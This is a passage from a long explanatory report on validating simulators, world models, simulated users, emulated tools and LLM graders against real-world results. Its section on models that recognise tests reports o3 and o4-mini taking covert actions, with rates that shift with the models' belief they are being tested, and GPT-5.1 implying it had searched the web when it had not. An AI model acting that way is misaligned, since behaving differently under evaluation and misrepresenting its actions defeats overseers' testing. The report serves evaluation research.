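The retuned figures are somewhat inflated, because the team chose the settings using the same real runs it later used to calculate the SRCC. Under DoD's rule this is calibration, and validation would need new programs or new rooms. With only nine programs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. No real robot moves without error, so the best fit at zero error suggests that the simulator's model of movement errors was wrong.

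### Why optimisation finds a simulator's errors

Sliding and the overrated side grips in the warehouse are both examples of a general fault. Training rewards a program equally for real skill and for exploiting the simulator's errors. Kadian and colleagues mention simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and fall over instead of learning to walk, and game-playing agents from OpenAI that learned to "surf" on top of obstacles.

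Selecting software by its simulator score can do the same damage, even if nobody trains anything in the simulator. Suppose the warehouse company has 100 versions of its robot software, and each would succeed in 88% of real picks. The simulator is right on average, but its error varies between versions with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The largest overestimate among the 100 versions is typically about five points, so the best-looking version scores about 93%. Another 10,000 simulated picks would give about 93% again, because the simulator repeats the same error for that version. A validation study on randomly chosen versions would find no bias on average.

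Developers can guard against simulator errors by comparing simulated results with real ones after optimisation, using the version that the company wants to certify. A second simulator that they never used for training or selection also helps, if it doesn't share the first one's errors.

### SIMPLER and its ranking measure

The next well-known comparison, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), mostly avoided this problem. It tested policies (programs that choose a robot's actions) that had learned from recordings of real robots. They had never been in the simulator, so they could not have learned its quirks.

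The SIMPLER simulator copies two common robot setups. The team matched the robot's movements by replaying recorded commands in simulation and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the real one. They matched the camera images by putting a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copying real colours and textures onto the drawers and the robot. They then ran the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and on the real robots, for about 1,500 episodes.

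In tests with drawers, simulations with a real background and realistic drawers but an untuned robot arm produced more serious ranking errors than simulations with no visual matching. Li and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent appearance disrupted the policies.

They wanted a measure that would forgive a simulator for swapping two nearly equal policies but not for swapping a good one and a bad one. Their mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) works as follows. For each policy, the analyst finds all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among them. The MMRV is the average of these figures over all the policies:

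MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs i, j in the wrong order

Here R is the real success rate and N is the number of policies. In the earlier comparison of three grippers, simulator B ranked X and Y in the wrong order. Their real rates were 86% and 88%, so each gets 0.02, the gap between them. Z gets 0, and the average of the three values gives an MMRV of 0.013. Simulator A gets a perfect 0, even though it wrongly passed two grippers. Because MMRV measures only ranking, it can't support a certificate on its own.

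On three groups of tasks with six policies, SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average correlation of 0.924. Li and colleagues also ranked the policies by how closely their actions matched those in held-out recordings, a common way to choose between versions of a policy. This ranking had an MMRV of 0.375 and a correlation of 0.308.

SIMPLER also predicted that the colouring of the robot's arm would affect one policy much more than another, before anyone had tested this on a real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one realistic arm colouring and in none with the original colouring, while the other policy was much less sensitive. The team then covered a real arm in gift wrap and found the same difference between the policies. Because the prediction came before the real test, this result is better evidence than a match found afterwards.

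The simulator was less accurate at predicting absolute success rates. In the drawer tests, simulated and real success rates still differed by 13.6 percentage points with all the visual matching in place. Li and colleagues say they aim to give developers a quick signal of progress, not to replace real tests. A developer who uses that signal to choose among many versions is again favoring those that benefit from the simulator's errors, and should test the chosen version on a real robot.

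Whether a simulation is useful at all can depend on how closely it copies the real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real results on four tasks with scores on a standard simulated benchmark and found a Spearman rank correlation of −0.475, so better simulated scores tended to go with worse real performance. With simulations built to resemble the real tests, the correlation was 0.895.

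### How a world model produces a verdict

Building such copies takes a lot of work for every new object, and soft things such as bags and cloth are hard to simulate. Many researchers have therefore turned to world models, simulators that learn from data to predict what follows from an action. Most of those now used to test robots generate video. A test goes through these steps:

1. The tester gives the world model a real photograph of the scene and gives the policy an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl".
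2. The policy looks at the picture and chooses its next few movements.
3. The world model generates the video frames that it predicts would follow.
4. The policy looks at these frames and chooses again, until time runs out.
5. A judge decides from the video whether the robot did the task. The judge may be a person or a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.

The predicted success rate is the share of generated videos that the judge marks as successful. The world model generates each new frame from its own earlier frames, so small errors can grow over a long task. The judge is also part of the measurement, so it needs the checks described earlier for scoring programs.

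The training data leave a less obvious gap, which *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls the action-coverage gap. A world model learns the effects of actions from recordings, so it learns little about actions that rarely appear in them. Human drivers hardly ever steer into a barrier, for example, so their recordings rarely show what happens next. If the policy under test steers into one, the world model will still generate a video, even though it has little data on the outcome.

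Adding recordings of failures to the training data helps only partly. According to *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, current world model designs still struggle to learn what an action causes, because they treat the action as background information rather than as the cause of what follows.

### WorldGym

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a single world model on recordings from nine kinds of robot and used GPT-4o as the judge. Policies ranked the same in the world model as in a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality. But scores in the world model were too low for actions like those in its training data and too high for unfamiliar ones. The robot arm's movements looked right, but its contact with objects was often unrealistic.

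An error that changes sign like this can reverse a ranking, as the overrated side grips did in the warehouse. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. Training a policy inside a world model makes this more likely, because it can steer the policy toward actions the model overrates. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies this way and then, rightly, tests them on physical robot arms.

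A later version of the work, *WorldGym*, reported that success rates in the world model and on real robots "highly correlate". Papernotes, a site that summarises papers, gives the correlation as 0.78. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reran part of this test in October 2026 with five world models, three policies and 17 tasks. It replaced GPT-4o as the judge with Claude Opus 5.5, which sees only three frames of each video and could miss a cup that the robot knocked over and set upright again. The rerun took its real success rates from an earlier publication and added no real trials.

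### Robot policies in a Veo-based simulator

The most extensive published check against real robots comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what four cameras would see as a two-armed robot moved. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks.

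In familiar scenes, each policy faced 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people scored the videos. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. The real rates are also uncertain. If a policy succeeds in half of 80 trials, its measured success rate has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so luck could easily reverse the order of two policies less than about 15 points apart.

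The team also used an image editor to alter the background, add small or large toys as distractions, or replace the object that the robot had to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would hurt performance most and the distractions least, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. With only four kinds of change, however, a correlation that high could arise by chance. For new objects, every policy did so badly that the simulator's results hardly distinguished them.

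The videos also showed why the best policy failed. When told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush, it often went for a more familiar object, such as a banana. A developer can use that information even if the predicted success rate is inaccurate.

In a further experiment, the team searched for dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. Both happened again when the team staged the scenes with real props. These are individual examples, so they don't show how many real dangers the simulator would miss.

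Choromanski and colleagues list the known failures. Objects sometimes appear from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. Contact with small objects is often simulated incorrectly. Each test lasts 8 seconds, and keeping all the camera views consistent for a minute or more remains unsolved.

### Larger comparisons in 2026

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) examined what makes a world model reliable for evaluating policies. It compared seven world models on eight tasks, using more than 324,000 test runs, and found that reliability depends on the training data, how the model represents actions and its memory of earlier frames. A new model built on these findings scored 14.9% higher than strong competing models on the study's main measure of agreement. The large number of runs reduces only the sampling error, as with the 10,000 simulated picks.

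Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, a test of the company's own product, reports the highest correlation, 0.986, and a perfect ranking for the policies that a competing simulator had also covered. Across all eight policies, human judges correctly identified the best and the worst but put some of the other six in the wrong order. Runway says that the study measures only ranking and that the company is still working on predicting actual success rates.

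| Comparison | Policies | Real evidence | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitat | 9 | 405 runs in 3 room layouts | SRCC of 0.18 for success, 0.844 after retuning |
| SIMPLER, Google Robot tasks | 6 | Part of about 1,500 episodes | MMRV 0.056, correlation 0.924 |
| Veo-based simulator | 8 | Over 1,600 trials on 5 tasks | Accurate ranking, success rates too low |
| WorldGym tasks, rerun of October 2026 | 3 | Published success rates on 17 tasks | Compares five world models |
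| Runway | 8 | Earlier real comparisons | Best and worst correct, some swaps between |

These results support using a simulator to decide which policies to test first. With enough paired trials, a company can also use one to run fewer real tests, as Badithela and colleagues did. None of the results would let the warehouse company certify a 90% success rate from simulation alone.

### The admissibility ladder

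World-model papers use different kinds of evidence to evaluate their models. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that even work close to real decisions varies in how directly it tests the model. It lists DayDreamer, which was judged only by how well robots learned with it. Other papers report how realistic the generated video looks.

Oefinger and colleagues argue that a world model has to be validated before engineers can rely on its results. In a conventional test, engineers use a trusted simulator to evaluate an untrusted policy, but a world model is itself an unverified product of machine learning. They propose five levels of validation, and a model has to pass each level before moving to the next.

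| Level | What the developer has to show | Tried so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, generation quality | The video is coherent and stable | Yes |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Yes |
| L2, envelope-declared | The model reacts correctly within stated conditions and a time limit, and refuses anything outside them | Only the time limit |
| L3, failure-attributable | Testers can tell the model's failures from the policy's | No |
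| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Within the stated conditions, results in the model correlate with real results | No |

The lower levels were tested on two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each model generated a video for each of 400 commanded manoeuvres, such as a left curve or a stop. A separate program then worked out the car's path from each video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
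| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same with features more sensitive to motion (CD-FVD, lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos that show the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista made better video than Epona but followed commands less well, so a buyer who chose by picture quality would have bought the worse simulator for testing a driving policy. Vista stayed within the limit of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane, for less time than the two seconds or so a car needs to stop when braking hard from 50 km/h. Both models were also poor at stopping and starting, and a safety test depends heavily on whether the car stops.

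A comparison of two models is enough to show that picture quality and command-following can diverge, but not how often they do. The models differ in design, size and training data, and the team scored Vista on previously released videos but generated Epona's itself. The program that measured the paths is off by 0.77 metres on average even with real video. Most importantly, the command-following scores compare the video with the command, not with what a real car would have done. The 3.2-second figure for Epona is therefore a limit on how long it follows commands, and doesn't show that the other cars and pedestrians in its videos react realistically.

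L4 is also too weak for a certificate because it requires only a correlation. A buyer should add a limit on the difference between simulated and real success rates.

L2 may be the hardest level to reach, because the model has to detect when an input is outside the range it can handle. One proposal is to train several models and withhold a verdict when their outputs differ. But models trained on the same careful driving may all give the same wrong answer. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general method exists yet for defining the boundary of that range and detecting inputs outside it.

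### Can a learned simulator supply safety evidence?

Oefinger and colleagues argue that a world model's gap from reality is "immeasurable" because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded. Engineers can check parts of a physics-based simulator separately, such as the friction value or the brakes, but a video generator has no friction value to look up. If a test that uses a video generator gives the wrong verdict, engineers can't easily find out why or tell where else it will be wrong.

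Testers can measure a learned world model's error by making some of the futures it predicts happen, so "immeasurable" is too strong. They do the same for physics-based simulators, which also calculate futures that nobody has recorded. Choromanski and colleagues tested a world model this way when they rebuilt the edited scenes with props. The combined estimate described earlier also works for any kind of simulator, as long as the paired trials are a fair sample of the conditions in the certificate.

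So measured agreement can be enough within declared limits. The warehouse company could state that its world model covers rigid boxes of up to 2 kg, gripped from above, for picks of up to 8 seconds. It could then run randomly chosen paired picks within those limits and give no verdict on software that grips from the side. This follows the helicopter project's rule that engineers may use a fitted curve between tested points but not beyond them. The company would still need new paired picks for each new version of the robot's software.

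The reply works for dropped boxes but not for injuries, because the company can measure how well the model agrees with reality only for events that happen often enough to count. To show with 95% confidence that a world model predicts at least 95% of real injuries, the company would need data on 59 injuries, all correctly predicted. It could use a dummy hand with a force sensor instead, but that would test the model on contact, where current world models are weakest. Video also shows where the gripper is but not how hard it presses.

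For rare harm, a world model is useful mainly for finding scenarios to test physically. If the simulated robot closes its gripper on a hand, engineers can stage the same scene with a dummy. The buyer learns very little about the real robot from simulations in which this never happens.

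## Simulated users, test environments and proxy tasks for language models

Engineers can stage a robot accident with a dummy, but a language model that answers customers or gives medical advice affects people and computer systems, so its testers need other substitutes. They commonly use four, and each must be compared with reality separately.

| Stand-in | Example | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
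| A model playing the user | A language model asks to return an air purifier | The system's success with real customers |
| A model or mock-up playing software tools | A program imitates an airline's booking system | The replies and effects of the real booking system |
| A model grading answers | A second language model marks each answer right or wrong | Experts' marks for the same answers |
| A short task in place of a dangerous or lengthy one | Written questions about laboratory work | Success in the laboratory |

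### The same agent with simulated and real customers

Researchers have studied simulated users most closely on τ-bench, which tests agents (language models that can operate software) on customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent reads and changes a small database while a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

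In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. They kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 tasks and the scoring the same, and collected three human conversations per task. They also ran 31 simulated customers on the same tasks.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient ones. The success rate with people has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the 14-point gap. A buyer who required a 70% success rate would have accepted the agent based on the most lenient simulator's results but rejected it based on the results with people.

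The simulated customers were too helpful. People wrote 29% of their messages in three words or fewer, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. In one returns task, the simulated customer gave its name and postcode in a full sentence and finished in three turns, while the human customer gave information only when asked and needed eight. With four models that developers had trained specially to imitate people, the agent's success rate fell below its rate with human customers instead of rising above it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

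A simulator can be too harsh on some tasks and too lenient on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people in the US |
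| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages differ by only about five points because the errors partly offset each other, as they did for bags and boxes. The average absolute gap per level is 15.1 points.

Some of this pattern comes from the sorting. If a task fails five times out of five and nothing else is known about it, a reasonable estimate of its chance of success on the next run is one in seven, or 14%. The sorting could therefore account for almost half of the 31% at the hardest level. It explains very little of the drop from 60% to 39%, because the same reasoning would predict a drop only to 57%.

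The error also varied with the customers' dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulation and reality was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A certificate that gave only the simulated average would not show which customers the agent serves worst. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success on all 115 shop tasks varied from 67.0% to 75.9%.

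### Sounding human and giving the right result

Developers often validate a simulated user by checking whether it sounds human. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of programming agents, annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Other simulated users are easy to spot. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed a naturalness check in 10.2% of conversations when told to act as a user, while UserLM-2.0, a small model trained for the role, passed in 71.8%.

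These figures don't show whether an agent succeeds as often with the simulated user as with a real one. Kantharuban and Mueller's *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) checked both, using 483 of the human conversations from the τ-bench study. The agent had succeeded in 61% of them. The table shows four ways of making GPT-5.4 Mini play the customer.

| Simulated customer | Error in the agent's success rate | Error in the share of failures that the customer caused |
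| --- | --- | --- |
| No added persona | 9 points | 8 points |
| PPol, which generates personas designed for realism | 22 points | 32 points |
| RealUserSim, with personas taken from real conversations | 5 points | 38 points |
| CUE, the researchers' own method | 10 points | 10 points |

PPol was the hardest of the four for a judge model to tell from a person, yet its error in the success rate was more than twice that of the model with no persona. RealUserSim came closest to the right success rate but was the least accurate about why conversations failed. Its close match on the success rate therefore probably depends on errors that offset each other, and might not hold for a new version of the agent.

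Prompting a simulated user to act realistically can also make the simulation less accurate. Zhou and colleagues told a simulated customer to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the average gap between simulated and human success, calculated by level of difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points.

Training a model specifically to simulate users may work better. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an average gap of 6.9 points for its trained simulator and 18.8 for GPT-5.5 in the same role. In the τ-bench study, separate groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on a similar measure, so such data may not reveal gaps much smaller than 6.9. Most of these comparisons use the same few hundred American conversations, and a simulator that matches them well might imitate customers elsewhere poorly.

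Three conversations per task are too few to reveal much about any single task. Lin and colleagues point out that the problem is worse with only one real result per task. A set of tasks that each have a 50% chance of success on every attempt would then be indistinguishable from a set in which half the tasks always succeed and half always fail.

Simulated people tend to be too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients from 17 models with real respondents who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The real respondents' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients' answers. Larger models and different prompts didn't remove the problem, though giving the model a real patient's symptom profile reduced it. If a therapy program were tested only on such simulated patients, the tests would rarely include an unusual one.

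### Simulated patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, decided how urgently to seek care and named conditions that might be responsible. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the participant.

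| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participant using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a model, and was better at naming conditions.

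The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. A perfect simulation would give a regression slope of 1, meaning that a scenario ten points easier for simulated participants would also be ten points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and about zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. Each slope comes from only ten scenarios, but the upper ends of their confidence intervals were all below 0.65.

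Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also reading about an illness rather than suffering from it, so this study too is a proxy for the behavior of patients who are frightened or in pain.

### Emulated tools

A tester who wants to know whether an agent would send money to the wrong account can't let it use a real bank. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the replies of the agent's tools. It covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would be valid failures in the real world.

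ToolEmu's 68.8% covers only failures that the emulator found, so it doesn't measure how many real failures the emulator missed. The corresponding figure for the warehouse simulator was 62.5%, yet that simulator missed half the real failures. A reviewer reading a transcript can also overlook an invented reply that the real tool would never give.

τ-bench avoids invented replies by implementing its tools in working code. The code gives the same reply to the same request every time, and programmers can check it against its specification. But it may be more reliable than a real booking system, which sometimes times out, shows an outdated seat count or accepts only part of a change. If an agent never meets these faults in testing, the test doesn't show that it can handle them.

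A mocked-up tool is often the easiest of the four stand-ins to validate. The company can send the same few thousand harmless requests to the mock-up and the real system and compare the replies, including error messages. For payments and deletions, it can replace the real system with the practice copy that many software firms keep for their own testing. Researchers seem to have paid less attention to validating mocked-up tools than to validating simulated users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based simulators for agents, sorts work on simulator validity into faithfulness to real users and properties such as efficiency and richness of feedback. Neither category covers whether a mocked-up tool replies as the real one would.

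### Correcting a grader's pass rate

Suppose the warehouse company also sells a chat assistant, and a language model grades 1,000 of its answers and passes 90%. Experts have marked a separate set of answers, from which the company knows that the grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, the grader's passes come from two sources:

0.90 = 0.95 × θ + 0.20 × (1 − θ) = 0.20 + 0.75 × θ

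θ = (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.75 ≈ 0.933

The true rate is about 93%, higher than the measured 90%. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader wrongly fails 47 of the 933 good ones and wrongly passes 13 of the 67 bad ones. With a different grader, the measured rate could be too high. If the grader passed 60% of bad answers and still failed the same share of good ones, a measured 90% would imply a true rate of about 86%.

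Statisticians call the share of good answers passed the sensitivity and the share of bad answers failed the specificity, here 0.95 and 0.80. The general formula is

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model does the grading, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way as above.

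### When the grader's error rates are uncertain

The company has only estimated the 95% and the 20%, so the result is uncertain too. If the grader really passes 90% of good answers, the formula gives a true rate of 100%. If it passes 98%, the formula gives 89.7%. Experts who saw the grader pass 95 of 100 good answers couldn't rule out either 90% or 98%.

The table shows how the result depends on the number of answers the experts marked, assuming they found the same error rates each time.

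| Answers marked by experts | Standard error of the true rate | Lower 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates known exactly | 1.3 points | 91.3% |
| 1,000 good and 1,000 bad | 1.5 points | 90.8% |
| 100 good and 100 bad | 3.0 points | 88.4% |
| 20 good and 20 bad | 6.2 points | 83.1% |

The corrected estimate is 93.3% in all four rows, but if the buyer requires 90%, the assistant passes only in the first two. Almost all the extra uncertainty comes from the good answers, because most of the assistant's answers are good, so the experts should spend most of their time grading those. With a worse assistant, the bad answers would contribute more of the uncertainty.

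The correction becomes unreliable when the grader barely distinguishes good answers from bad. The denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in the estimates cause large changes in the result, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. The paper describes prediction-powered inference as an alternative.

Estimating a grader's error rates from too few expert labels can produce impossible or very imprecise results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check how often language models recommended items missing from a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it estimated the grader's specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In the τ-bench study, a GPT-5 judge checked the quality of the human conversations. It passed 34 of the 40 that an expert had passed and 2 of the 11 that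 the expert had failed. Because the expert failed only 11, the judge's true rate of wrong passes could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

A grader that misses most failures can make a poor system look perfect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed transaction agent. A near-zero failure rate from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate, and only human grading can supply what is missing.

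A company can use simulation to include uncertainty about the grader's error rates in its final estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On pairs labelled by people, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then redrew the papers and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applied the formula each time and took the middle 95% of the results as their interval. They assumed that the grader's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

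That assumption often fails when the system under test changes, much as the new robot software changed the warehouse simulator's error. Suppose a new version of the chat assistant makes more persuasive mistakes, so the grader now passes 50% of them but still passes 90% of all answers. Using the old error rates, the company would still calculate that 93% of answers are correct, but the true rate is now 89%. The company therefore needs experts to mark answers from every new version.

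Comparing two versions or conditions adds uncertainty because both estimates need correcting. In one comparison from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference could be anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

The company also has to decide whose judgment to treat as correct. In the τ-bench study, people considered their request successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic scorer had marked as failures. Some of those people may have been wrong, since they couldn't see the database and might not have noticed that the agent had returned the wrong item. But the scorer accepts only one final state, and the customer may have been happy with another. The company's accounts are the better reference for checking a refund, while the customer is the better judge of whether the agent was pleasant to deal with.

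### Written tests and laboratory work

AI developers and governments worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Testing this directly would be reckless, so they use written questions. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, reported that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about practical virology. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

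Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the same generation of models in a real laboratory, using a harmless virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All could search the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

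Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Although the models had scored high on written tests, the people who had them did not complete the sequence more often. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or materials for the second task.

The models may still have helped. With only nine completions, the success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis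 added after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The laboratory tasks were also a proxy. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A person with bad intentions would have to obtain everything alone, but might also have more than eight weeks. The result covers models from mid-2025 and can't be applied to stronger ones.

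Whether the written test's error is a safe one depends on the context of use. A test that overstates how much a model helps gives a false alarm to a regulator worried about misuse, but a false pass to a university buying a laboratory assistant for its students. Medical exams also produce false passes. In the British study, models scored above 80% on exam questions about some conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right.

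One trial can't show how to convert a written score into a laboratory success rate. As with the grippers, testers would need real results for several models with different scores, and each model would require another trial of this size. Choosing a proxy closer to the real work would be cheaper. Many more participants completed single steps than the whole sequence, so a short practical trial of the step that stops most people would produce more data for the same money.

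Short tasks used as proxies for long ones need a similar check. If an agent completes each one-hour piece of a project 95% of the time, and all 40 pieces must succeed, its chance of finishing the project is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The actual chance would be higher if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, or lower if it builds on an early one. Testers have to run the agent on some whole projects to find out which.

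### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a robot's grip, a language model's behaviour can change if the model detects signs of a test, such as hints that a user is artificial or company files that are too neat. The behaviour that testers measure then depends on the simulator as well as the model.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases that it classifies as tests and in 10% of cases that it classifies as real use. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. In real use, assuming it never mistakes a case for a test, the rate is 10%. If a new version recognised every test, the measured rate would fall to 1%, and the developer would see an improvement even though the rate for users was still 10%.

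This also weakens the usual remedy of comparing simulated trials with real ones. Paired picks work in the warehouse because a real pick is the same whether or not anyone is watching. If a language model detects that the supervised real trial is also a test, the simulated and real results will agree, but both will mispredict how the model behaves in unsupervised use.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to the task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief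 and more common when they weakened it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show this, because the model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

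### Tests built from real use

One response is to build tests from real conversations. OpenAI described such a method in December 2025, in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*. Researchers take past conversations with identifying details removed, delete the last answer and have a new model write another. The model sees a real user's question, typing errors included, so it has far fewer hints that it is being tested. The method revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something.

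These tests resemble the open-loop driving tests described earlier because the recording contains the user's reply to the old model's answer but not to the new model's. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tries to supply the missing replies for programming agents with a simulated user built from each recorded session. To check the simulated user, *SWE-WhatIf* identifies actions that the real user objected to, such as a change that the user later had undone. It then replays the session once with an agent that repeats those actions and once with an agent that avoids them. If the simulated user is faithful, the second agent should get the better result. This tests whether the difference between the two results is in the right direction, but not whether it is the right size.

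If the new model uses a tool to look up a flight that the old one didn't, the recording contains no reply, and the testers need an emulated tool again. Past traffic also contains few attempts at rare and serious misuse, and none of the new requests that people will make once a more capable model is available.

### Which engineering requirements carry over

| Requirement | Can testers of language models meet it? |
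| --- | --- |
| Separate data for calibration and validation | Yes. One set of human conversations can improve the simulated user and another can test it |
| Experts mark answers without seeing the grader's verdict | Yes, though the labelling form in the catalogue study displayed it |
| Paired real trials, drawn at random | Yes for harmless work such as customer service, no for dangerous tasks |
| Every version stored and available to rerun | Only if the tester holds a copy of the model |
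| A stated validation domain | In part. Testers can list the tasks, languages and groups of users |
| Extrapolation based on physical laws | No |
| Evidence that the system behaves the same in tests and in use | Not before release |

The version requirement is often hard to meet because many simulated users and graders run on another company's computers. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but its maker had retired it. A buyer can reduce this risk by insisting on simulators and graders whose files the tester may keep.

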